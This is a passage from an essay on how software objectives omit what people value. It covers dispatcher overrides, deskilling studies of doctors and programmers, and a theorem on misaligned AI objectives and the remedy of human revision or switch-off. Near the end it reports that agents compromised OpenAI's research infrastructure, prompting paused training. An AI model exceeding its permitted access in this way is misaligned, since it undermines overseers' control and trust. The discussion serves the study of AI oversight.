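When the dispatcher replaces plan A with plan B, Ortiz rides for 10 minutes instead of 90, but the override adds 20 van minutes. If the agency also counts each minute of a rider's time as half a van minute, the score improves from 210 to 190. An experiment that measured only van minutes would support forbidding the change, and a larger experiment would strengthen that conclusion.

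*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) examined 19,417 combinations of product and store at a supermarket chain whose software recommended orders to store managers. The managers in all five stores regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. These changes had no benefit under the costs in the software's objective, but the managers seem to have been accounting for the work of stocking shelves and the extra sales from keeping them full, which the objective left out. The researchers then built a rule from the managers' behaviour that spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock.

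The managers had found a fault in the objective. Once someone had worked out what the managers were doing, software could correct the fault better than they could. That is a good reason to study overrides before banning them, but a weaker reason to keep making them by hand.

In Alibaba's warehouses, the software's objective was to fill boxes tightly. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from its packing instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and that this slowed packing. Some workers found a better solution because they had information the software lacked. A worker may know, for instance, that a coat will fold smaller than its listed size. Others disliked the instructions or could not follow them exactly, as might happen when six items fit together in only one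 way.

The researchers wrote a new program that predicted when workers would switch boxes and changed the instructions in advance. They tested it over two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. According to the published abstract, among packages where the program expected a switch, switching fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and packing time fell by 4.5 percent. The new instructions could look worse on the old measure, since a larger box leaves more empty space, but people could carry them out faster. The engineers learned something about the objective even from the workers' clumsiness, because a plan that people cannot follow is worse than its score indicates.

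The car parts retailer is a harder case. Some of its stores belong to independent owners, who prefer to keep less stock. When managers overrode the software, they reduced stock 37 percent of the time for these stores, compared with 7 percent for the company's own stores. FM magazine treats this as harmful pressure, since the parts would probably have sold. But an owner who is short of cash may have good reason not to tie it up in parts, and a model that only predicts which parts will sell doesn't account for that. Whether the managers were wrong depends partly on whether the retailer thinks it should consider the owners' finances as well as its own.

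This argument could excuse any bad override, because staff can always say afterwards that they had some higher aim. An organization can check what they say by looking for a pattern that random tinkering wouldn't produce. If dispatchers change plans to spare riders long journeys, their overrides should be concentrated on runs with long rides, and those rides should get shorter. The supermarket managers' changes had such a pattern. They depended on factors like case size relative to daily demand and available shelf space, which matter a great deal to whoever unpacks the delivery.

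The experiments are still a reason to be wary of protecting all staff discretion. But none of them tested whether staff could say what was wrong with an objective, and people who are poor at adjusting forecasts can still notice that an objective leaves out riders' time. Organizations may do best to restrict routine overrides and work harder to preserve the knowledge behind informative ones.

### Six safeguards

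| Safeguard | Main thing it protects against | Main cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording why each parameter has its value | Numbers that outlast their reasons | A few minutes for each number | Proposed |
| Logging and reviewing overrides | Knowledge that never reaches managers | Staff time, and some loss of trust if managers misuse the log | Field experiments on limits and filters; written reasons only recommended |
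| Regular planning by hand | Fading skill | A few days a year | Proposed for planning offices |
| Moving field staff into planning | Dependence on one expert, and ignorance of the work | Months of training | Common, but with little measurement of its effects |
| Independent re-optimization | Waste under the existing objective | Consultants or researchers | Tested on real schedules |
| A different objective in some areas | A bad objective with nothing to compare it to | Two sets of rules at once | Tried in pilots |

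### Writing down the reasons

An agency that records its reasons would note beside each parameter where the number came from, who last checked it and what should prompt another check. The entry for boarding time might read, "Timed at 40 stops, all on vans with ramps. Time again if we buy vans with lifts." Writing this note takes a few minutes when someone sets the number, but reconstructing it years later may be impossible, as La Poste discovered when courts asked for papers it no longer had.

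Records also go out of date. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), a study of specialist emergency dispatchers, found that the documented resources of ambulance crews frequently differed from what the crews had. Good current information was usually in people's heads. Dispatchers might know that one team had started its shift with faulty equipment or that a hospital was short of space that day, none of which was in a daily database.

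A written reason is also useless if nobody reads it, like the explanation function that the Finnish accountants rarely opened. An agency can reduce this risk by setting a date for someone to go out and remeasure each important number. A reason on file shows where the 5 minutes came from, but only someone who knows the riders will ask whether the agency should also time their journeys.

### Logging overrides

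*Against Your Better Judgment?* recommends that organizations limit changes to forecasts, make managers justify each change in writing, and check the results later. It draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies. The advice is sensible, but a survey cannot show how much each step helps.

A log of staff's changes to a plan can do harm if it leaves out their reasons. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) describes drivers who carry out an AI system's decisions but sometimes take a shortcut or let a passenger off near the official stop at the passenger's request. If the system records the change without the request, the driver looks disobedient. Drivers who expect this will stop helping passengers or find ways to keep their changes out of the log.

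Planners often leave gaps in the log too. In *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) wanted software to learn the unwritten rules of planners at a Canadian forestry company with about 110 trucks. They had 48 months of weekly plans, but the planners did not always log their changes or distinguish regular rules from reactions to breakdowns and closed roads. The researchers therefore asked the planners for their most common rules, such as keeping certain trucks away from a certain block of forest, and simulated the changes these rules would produce.

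Their software then looked for the plan with the smallest value of

transport cost + *λ* × (sum of all differences from what the planners would be expected to do)

where a larger *λ* makes the software follow the planners more closely. The researchers tested it on 20 weeks of plans that they had kept out of its training. With all five rules in force, their preferred version came, on average, within 1.64 percent of the cost of a model that had the rules from the start. The planners reviewed the plans and found them realistic. But software that learns to keep trucks out of a block does not learn why. If the reason was a soft road that the company has since repaired, the trucks may go on avoiding it.

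The log should therefore hold the software's plan, the person's change and a one-sentence explanation. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, makes a similar proposal for research on decision software. Logging 20 overrides a day at a minute each would take a dispatch office 20 minutes. Managers could review a sample every month and look for recurring reasons.

Managers should be careful about automatic filters. Zalando's formula ranked each override by comparing the profit margins the company forecast for the two prices. That is a good way to find overrides that waste money, but a dispatch office that used the same method with van minutes in place of profit would block the change that helped Ortiz. The office could instead use the ranking to decide which overrides to discuss, and leave the dispatcher free to make them.

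### Planning by hand

Dispatchers can practise manual planning without sending vans out on the routes they draw up. Once a month, a dispatcher could plan part of the next day by hand, compare the result with the software's plan and explain the differences to a colleague. This would preserve some skill and restore the comparison that an office loses when everyone relies on the software.

The cost need not be high. Half a day a month is six days a year, or about $1,300 in pay at the top wage for a scheduler at LANTA, a bus agency in eastern Pennsylvania. The studies of pilots give some reason to expect a benefit, but planning vans is different from flying, and an office would have to test its dispatchers before and after to find out whether it helps.

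The exercise could also make the dispatcher better at saving van minutes but no better at questioning whether that is the right goal. The colleague should therefore ask who does badly under each plan, and the dispatcher should sometimes phone one of those riders to check.

### Cross-training at LANTA

LANTA, the Lehigh and Northampton Transportation Authority, had one full-time scheduler and one intern when the National Academies described it in *Managing the Transit Scheduling Workforce*. LANTA used the internship to teach its planners to make schedules. One planner, whose main job was to follow local land development, was also the official backup scheduler.

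This protects LANTA from depending on one person, as the Finnish accounting firm depended on its key user. It also brings in someone who knows where new buildings are going up and can see whether the buses still go where people need them. LANTA sends trainees out to check data and talk to drivers about running times. When a problem comes up, trainers ask the newcomer to suggest a solution before discussing its strengths and weaknesses.

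The training takes four to six months, and LANTA thinks a scheduler needs about five years to become fully competent. A backup could probably keep the buses running if the scheduler left, but might take years to match the scheduler's judgment. LANTA also reported that scheduling software "took away the ability to teach manual scheduling." The agency used to learn from people's manual work who had a talent for the job, and now it sometimes discovers that someone is unsuited only after committing to them.

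Many agencies recruit schedulers with driving experience. In the National Academies survey, 19 of 36 agencies hired new schedulers mostly from their own staff. Of the 25 that hired at least partly from inside, 16 said that new schedulers had often been drivers. Two agencies brought drivers or planners into scheduling temporarily. The practice is feasible, but the survey did not measure whether former drivers make better schedules or notice sooner that an objective is wrong. LANTA's case also concerns ordinary buses, since a contractor runs its paratransit.

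### A second solution and a second objective

Independent re-optimization has the strongest evidence behind it, at least for finding waste. It quantified the waste in Metro Mobility's schedules without relying on the schedulers' memories. An agency could repeat it every few years and pay for it out of the savings. But a second team given the same objective will reproduce any mistake in it. The agency would learn more if it also gave the team members its data and a plain description of the service and asked them to write their own objective. Someone would then have to justify a choice wherever the two objectives differed.

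An agency has to try a different objective to see what it does in practice. It could add riders' time to the software's objective in half of its districts for three months, keep the current objective in the rest, and compare van hours, ride times and complaints. Riders in the two halves would get different service, and the agency would need enough districts to tell a real effect from ordinary variation. The results would show how many extra van hours shorter rides require, but the agency would still have to decide whether shorter rides justify those hours.

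Chicago's transit authority, the CTA, has tried something close to this with buses. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) describes pilots in which software recommended departure times that would keep the gaps between buses even, and the CTA told drivers it would not enforce punctuality during the pilots. On one route, drivers followed the recommendations less often when the recommended times were further from the timetable. They may have found it hard to go against an old rule, and some thought leaving late would shorten their breaks.

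In both pilots, the drivers who did not follow the recommendations had more seniority on average. The researchers suggest that these drivers may trust their own way of dealing with delays, but also warn that junior drivers may have faced different conditions. They recommend better training and incentives so that experienced drivers comply more. The CTA should first ask those drivers why they left when they did, because some may have known something about the route that the software did not account for.

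## Are people who work with AI losing the skills to check it?

Planning software does most of the work and leaves people to correct the result. People are now supposed to catch the mistakes of other AI systems too. For example, a doctor examines a patient while software marks suspicious spots on the screen, and a programmer reads code that an AI assistant has written.

If people catch fewer mistakes than they used to, experts may have lost the skill of checking AI's work, novices may never have gained it, or people who still have it may be trying less hard. To detect a lost skill, researchers have to test the same people without AI before and after they get used to it. To find out whether novices failed to gain the skill, researchers need to compare them with novices who learned without AI. If people are merely trying less hard, they should improve as soon as they have a reason to concentrate.

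### Finding polyps without help

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. Some of these are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to later develop bowel cancer or die of it. Detection software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

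Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The doctors still did some examinations without it, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the figures for these. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means that in about one patient in 17, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

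The study compared two periods without randomizing patients, so something else may have changed between them, such as the patients' ages. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients of 60 or over as in younger ones. If doctors found adenomas in 15 percent of younger patients, for example, the rate for older patients would be about 39 percent. The share of older patients would then have to drop by 25 percentage points to explain the whole fall. That would be a very large shift, and the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The season, a longer trend or the reasons for the patients' visits could still have played a part.

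*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. Thirteen doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because the national registry already records this.

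| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed the same.

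The trial could still have missed a real loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall to about 23 percent to a rise to about 31 percent, and a fall to 23 percent would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss, although time in the study had no significant effect on how many polyps doctors found.

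Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations during the months when they did others without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when detection software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box might look around less for a while even without it, then return to old habits. That would mean the Polish doctors were searching less but could still search properly. But a few months of unaided practice could also restore a skill that had faded, so recovery alone does not show whether doctors had lost the skill or had only been searching less.

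The Norwegian doctors also spent more time inspecting the bowel when the software was on, which is some evidence against the idea that doctors search less with AI. The timings are only a rough guide, because they leave out many examinations in which the doctor removed or sampled tissue.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after they started using the software. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may get better over three years anyway, and the study had no group that never used AI to show whether they would have improved more without it.

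### Learning to program with an assistant

The best experiment on novices comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well programmers with and without AI learned Trio, a library for running several operations at once in the programming language Python. Anthropic recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but did not know Trio.

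The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. The researchers gave half the engineers a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write both programs correctly if asked. The others could use documentation and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, skills people need to check code written by AI.

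Engineers with the assistant scored 17 percent lower than those without it. The Decoder reports averages of around 50 percent with AI and 65 percent without, so the 17 seems to mean percentage points. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen engineer without AI would outscore a randomly chosen engineer with it about 70 percent of the time. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

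The researchers watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the engineer did | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more as the session went on | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
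| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |

Engineers in the last row let the AI write the code and still did better on the quiz than the average engineer without AI. But the six rows cover only 26 people, about four in each, and they chose their own methods, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them, much as Bainbridge's plant operators learned.

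The engineers had never used Trio before this experiment, so it shows a failure to gain a skill rather than the loss of one. The quiz came straight after the programming, so it can't show whether the gap would last. The researchers also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which may have discouraged them from stopping to learn.

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) reports a more encouraging result from an earlier experiment. Beginners who used OpenAI's Codex wrote programs that were 1.8 times as correct as those of beginners without it. On later tests without AI, the two groups did about equally well. The Codex group did slightly better after a week, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups had to modify code by hand during the training, which may have given the beginners the practice that some of Anthropic's engineers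 skipped, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, let them request AI help, and then tested them again without it. People asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse in the final test. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers link the weaker results to help that replaced people's own reasoning, which fits the pattern among Anthropic's engineers.

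*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for signs in their practice records that they were relying on AI. Stronger signs went with slower growth in skill among users with no link to two elite contests, but not among users on the contests' rosters. Among newcomers who reached one of the contests, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern that suggests AI use even tended to perform better when working without AI. This may be because the contests admit people who used AI to learn and exclude those who used it to avoid practising. These are correlations, but they suggest a problem for employers, because two programmers can hand in equally good work with AI even when only one could find a mistake in it.

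*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns against concluding that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover far more people, but they show how people apply the skills they have and little about whether they are learning new ones.

### Engineers who worry about their own skills

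In August 2025 Anthropic studied how AI was changing its own staff's work by surveying 132 engineers and researchers, interviewing 53 people and examining records of how staff used its coding tool. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that staff were more productive but worried about losing skills and jobs. According to a summary of the study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, staff used Claude in 60 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. The summary also describes a "supervision paradox," in which people need deep technical skill to oversee AI but may lose that skill by relying on it.

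The engineers' worries are informed, since they know both the code and the AI. But the study did not test whether anyone had become worse at finding errors. Anthropic asked respondents for their names in the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, and an engineer may hesitate to tell an employer in writing that they can no longer do part of their job. Anthropic also asked them to estimate, in bands of 20 percentage points, how much they had used AI 12 months earlier, so the comparison with the previous year depends on memory. People may also not notice their own decline. The Finnish accountants discovered how much they had forgotten only after their software was gone.

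Some of what the engineers fear may be a loss of effort rather than skill. Shen and Tamkin cite a survey in which office workers reported thinking less hard when they used generative AI, but they note that such surveys cannot establish the cause.

An employer could test whether an engineer is losing the skill to check AI-written code by planting ten errors in it and counting how many the engineer catches during ordinary review. It could then repeat the test with similar code, this time telling the engineer that there are errors to find. An engineer who catches four the first time and nine the second still has the skill but isn't using it in ordinary review. One who catches four both times has either lost the skill or never had it, and only an earlier test or a comparison with other engineers could show which. The first engineer needs more time or a better reason to check, and the second needs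 training.

### Judging what is worth doing

These studies all examined how well people carry out a task set by someone else. Doctors looked for polyps, engineers wrote assigned programs, and other participants solved puzzles. None tested whether people could tell when a task had the wrong goal.

In colonoscopy, the detection rate is open to question as an objective because it is a proxy for preventing cancer. Critics say that the software mainly finds tiny polyps that are very unlikely to become dangerous. If so, a hospital could raise its rate without preventing much cancer. Pedersen and colleagues say that counting only polyps of 5 millimetres or more may show whether the software helps with the ones that matter. But researchers raised this question about the measure, and the trial did not test whether doctors who used AI had become less likely to raise it themselves.

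The study that comes closest to measuring people's judgment of goals is about AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. They first had to measure how much the researchers agreed with each other.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident.

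The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. In a stricter comparison, limited to 50 of the pairs, agreement was 83 percent.

Agreement is not the same as being right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

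*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An agreement rate of 77 percent implies that each researcher picks the better proposal 87 percent of the time, and a rate of 53 percent implies only 62 percent. Both figures may be too high, because researchers with the same training can make the same mistakes. The higher figure applies only to pairs with a fairly clear winner. Experienced people judging an ordinary pair alone do not seem very reliable.

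Baig and colleagues classified the reasons for disagreement from transcripts of the discussions. In 17 percent of cases someone had misread the proposal, which a second reading could fix. In 23 percent the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on other models. In 21 percent they weighed or combined a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. More facts might not settle that last kind of disagreement, just as they might not settle how much Ortiz's time is worth.

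The AI models did worse than the researchers. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48 percent at its lowest. The others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

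One of the models' weaknesses looks a lot like failing to question an objective. The researchers told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When two proposals answered the same question, the models often focused on this anyway. They improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs when the researchers removed the question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69 percent. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people.

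Models do much better once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and measured how efficiently they designed experiments. To reach the same score, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human attempts. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Human judgment about goals is therefore more valuable for now, but these studies do not show whether it is getting better or worse.

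TASTE cannot show that either, because it measured the researchers' judgment only once and had no earlier results for comparison. Choosing between two finished proposals is also easier than questioning an objective, because someone has already described the alternatives. A researcher could be good at choosing between proposals and still not notice that a whole team was working on the wrong problem.

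To look for a decline, every year or two someone could ask a new group of similarly experienced researchers to score the same 135 proposals without AI. Later groups might agree less with the choices made in 2026 because their judgment had weakened, but they might also know which techniques had since failed. Older proposals with known results would make a better test, provided the scorers had not heard those results.

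## How far do these lessons apply to overseeing advanced AI?

The worry about scheduling software has a counterpart for advanced AI, which is easiest to examine one step at a time:

1. People who do a job themselves learn things that nobody has written into its objective.
2. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, are taking over research, programming and other work that used to teach people such things.
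3. The people who supervise the agents will know less and less about the work, and newcomers may never learn it.
4. They will therefore take longer to notice that an AI system is pursuing the wrong goal.
5. AI works faster than people and in more places than a van scheduler, so a wrong goal will do more damage in the meantime.

The UPS case supports the idea that doing a job teaches people what its objective leaves out. There is much less evidence that bad goals survive because people have lost that knowledge, since staff at La Poste and Gap knew what was wrong. The claim that AI will do more damage than routing software rests mostly on theory. It is easier to check how much work people are handing over to AI, because AI companies have begun to publish figures on this.

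### How much work people hand over

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents finish tasks for the company's researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
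| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents complete 80 percent of routine tasks and 20 percent of awkward ones. If 5 percent of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall completion rate is 23 percent. If researchers become choosier and the routine share rises to 43 percent, the completion rate doubles to 46 percent with no change in the agents. The agents have certainly improved, but part of the gain may come from researchers becoming better at judging what agents do well.

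The volume of work makes close supervision difficult. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing this work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent may spend much of it waiting for an experiment to finish, but a supervisor clearly can't follow every step. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that it completed most of a task from a broad request while people supervised. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind this figure.

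People still choose most of the goals. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up very little of what agents write. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment, though one had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

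University scientists seem more willing to ask AI for ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring new directions often asked it to propose what to investigate, but when they had a specific question, they had usually come up with it themselves. They followed up on about a third of its answers, though they may have checked others without sending another message.

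OpenAI's September report also mentions a change that could affect newcomers. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. As OpenAI says, this removed a bottleneck. But an experienced colleague who is asked to fix a beginner's experiment may also say that it is not worth running, and an agent that simply repairs it will not. In November's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. A lab that made such a trade would lose what the people who left knew, even if everyone who stayed remained as sharp as before.

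None of these figures shows that OpenAI's researchers have become worse at recognizing a bad goal, and the experiments with doctors and programmers did not test that either.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

The theoretical case that a wrong goal gets more dangerous as AI improves comes partly from a theorem first presented in 2020. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who relies on a "robot," meaning any AI system, to change the world. They assume that:

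- the person values *L* features of the world, and more of any feature is always better
- resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another
- the person gives the robot an objective that mentions only *J* of the features, where *J* is less than *L*
- the robot keeps raising that objective as far as it will go, and knows nothing about the features it leaves out.

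Their example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The value of a state is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. In the example, the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. With starting values chosen for illustration, the site develops like this:

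| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the objective | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The objective is useful at first, because the site has little revenue and plenty of well-being. Past the second row, every gain in the score makes the designers worse off. A manager who saw only the score would see steady improvement.

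The loss stops at 14.14 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero here. The theorem covers cases where an omitted feature can fall much further. The robot will eventually push the person below any given level of value, however low, if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for every value *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* to the person is *compact* (closed and bounded). In plain terms, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable.

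Two small cases show why this condition matters. Let *a* and *b* be features with *a* + *b* ≤ 0, and let the robot maximize only *a*. If the person's value is

−2^(−*a*) − 2^(−*b*)

then a shortage of either feature hurts more and more. The value is −2 when both are zero, about −8 when *a* = 3 and *b* = −3, and about −1,024 when *a* = 10 and *b* = −10. But if the value is just *a* + *b*, the person is always willing to swap one for the other, and the same robot does no harm however far it goes. The theorem therefore depends on people wanting some balance among the things they care about, which they usually do.

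Ordinary routing software has limited scope to cause harm. It can keep Ortiz on the van for ninety minutes, but it can only rearrange stops, and the van's shift ends. An AI system that can write software, spend money and send messages can affect far more of what its objective leaves out, which is the best reason to expect the same kind of mistake to cause greater harm.

### A remedy that depends on people

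Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In one, the robot holds every omitted feature constant, so that a higher score always means a better state. This is difficult in practice, since the designers left those features out partly because they could not list or measure them all.

The other remedy is to revise the objective. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. If the robot may destroy things for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If it is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices other features only as far as its objective requires, the person can do better by choosing the features with the highest *sensitivity*:

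(extra value from a little more of the feature) / (extra resources it uses)

For the recommendation site, each feature's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its current level. At the start, this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the original objective is sensible. When all four reach 5, every sensitivity is 1/10 and the designers should stop. If revenue and engagement each rise by one unit a month, that happens after four months. After six months the whole gain is gone, so designers who review the objective once a year will be too late.

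This remedy needs a person who can see what the objective omits, judge what matters most at the moment and act before the robot has moved too far. The robot must also let that person change its objective. The person can do all this without knowing how to do the robot's job. Ortiz could tell the van agency that ride times now matter more than van hours without ever having planned a run. If lost practice weakens the remedy, it does so mainly where people learned about the omitted features by doing the work.

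The theorem is not a forecast, because its model assumes a robot that never stops optimizing. Today's AI models have also learned a good deal about human values from their training text, and people can limit how hard a system pursues its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and later work for this last approach.

OpenAI has used something like the off switch. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model class at the time. In the reinforcement learning OpenAI analyzed, computing for Astra-class work fell by 59 percent the following week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing. People could still stop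 a particular activity, but doing so did little to reduce total computing.

### More code than software

Programming offers a current example of a proxy that no longer tracks its goal. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their *pull requests* (proposed code changes) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

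| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that received an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company met its target, and the developers don't appear to have cheated. The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, which suggests they didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that AI made each developer about 1.46 times as productive by this measure, and that company-wide changes account for the rest of the increase. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of their changes than before.

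The target, the number of pull requests, reflected the extra speed but not the fact that people were reading less of the code. This matters because review catches mistakes and is also one of the ways programmers learn how their colleagues' code works. He and colleagues could not measure how much the additional code accomplished.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that three generations of AI tools raised the number of *commits*, or saved changes to code, by a cumulative 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

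They attribute the gap to bottlenecks in the work people still do. Their estimate of how easily AI can substitute for human effort, an elasticity of 0.25, means that it substitutes badly. With equal weights on the two, chosen here for simplicity, output would be

(*A*^(−3)/2 + *H*^(−3)/2)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI's contribution and *H* is people's. If *A* rises by 180 percent and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Unlimited AI would raise it by only 26 percent.

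The extra commits may be good code waiting for someone to test it, approve it or decide whether anybody wants it. The figures can diverge even if nobody chose a bad objective. But a company that rewards commits will think it is doing much better than it is, and may try to speed things up by removing the human steps, some of which help people find out what the software is for.

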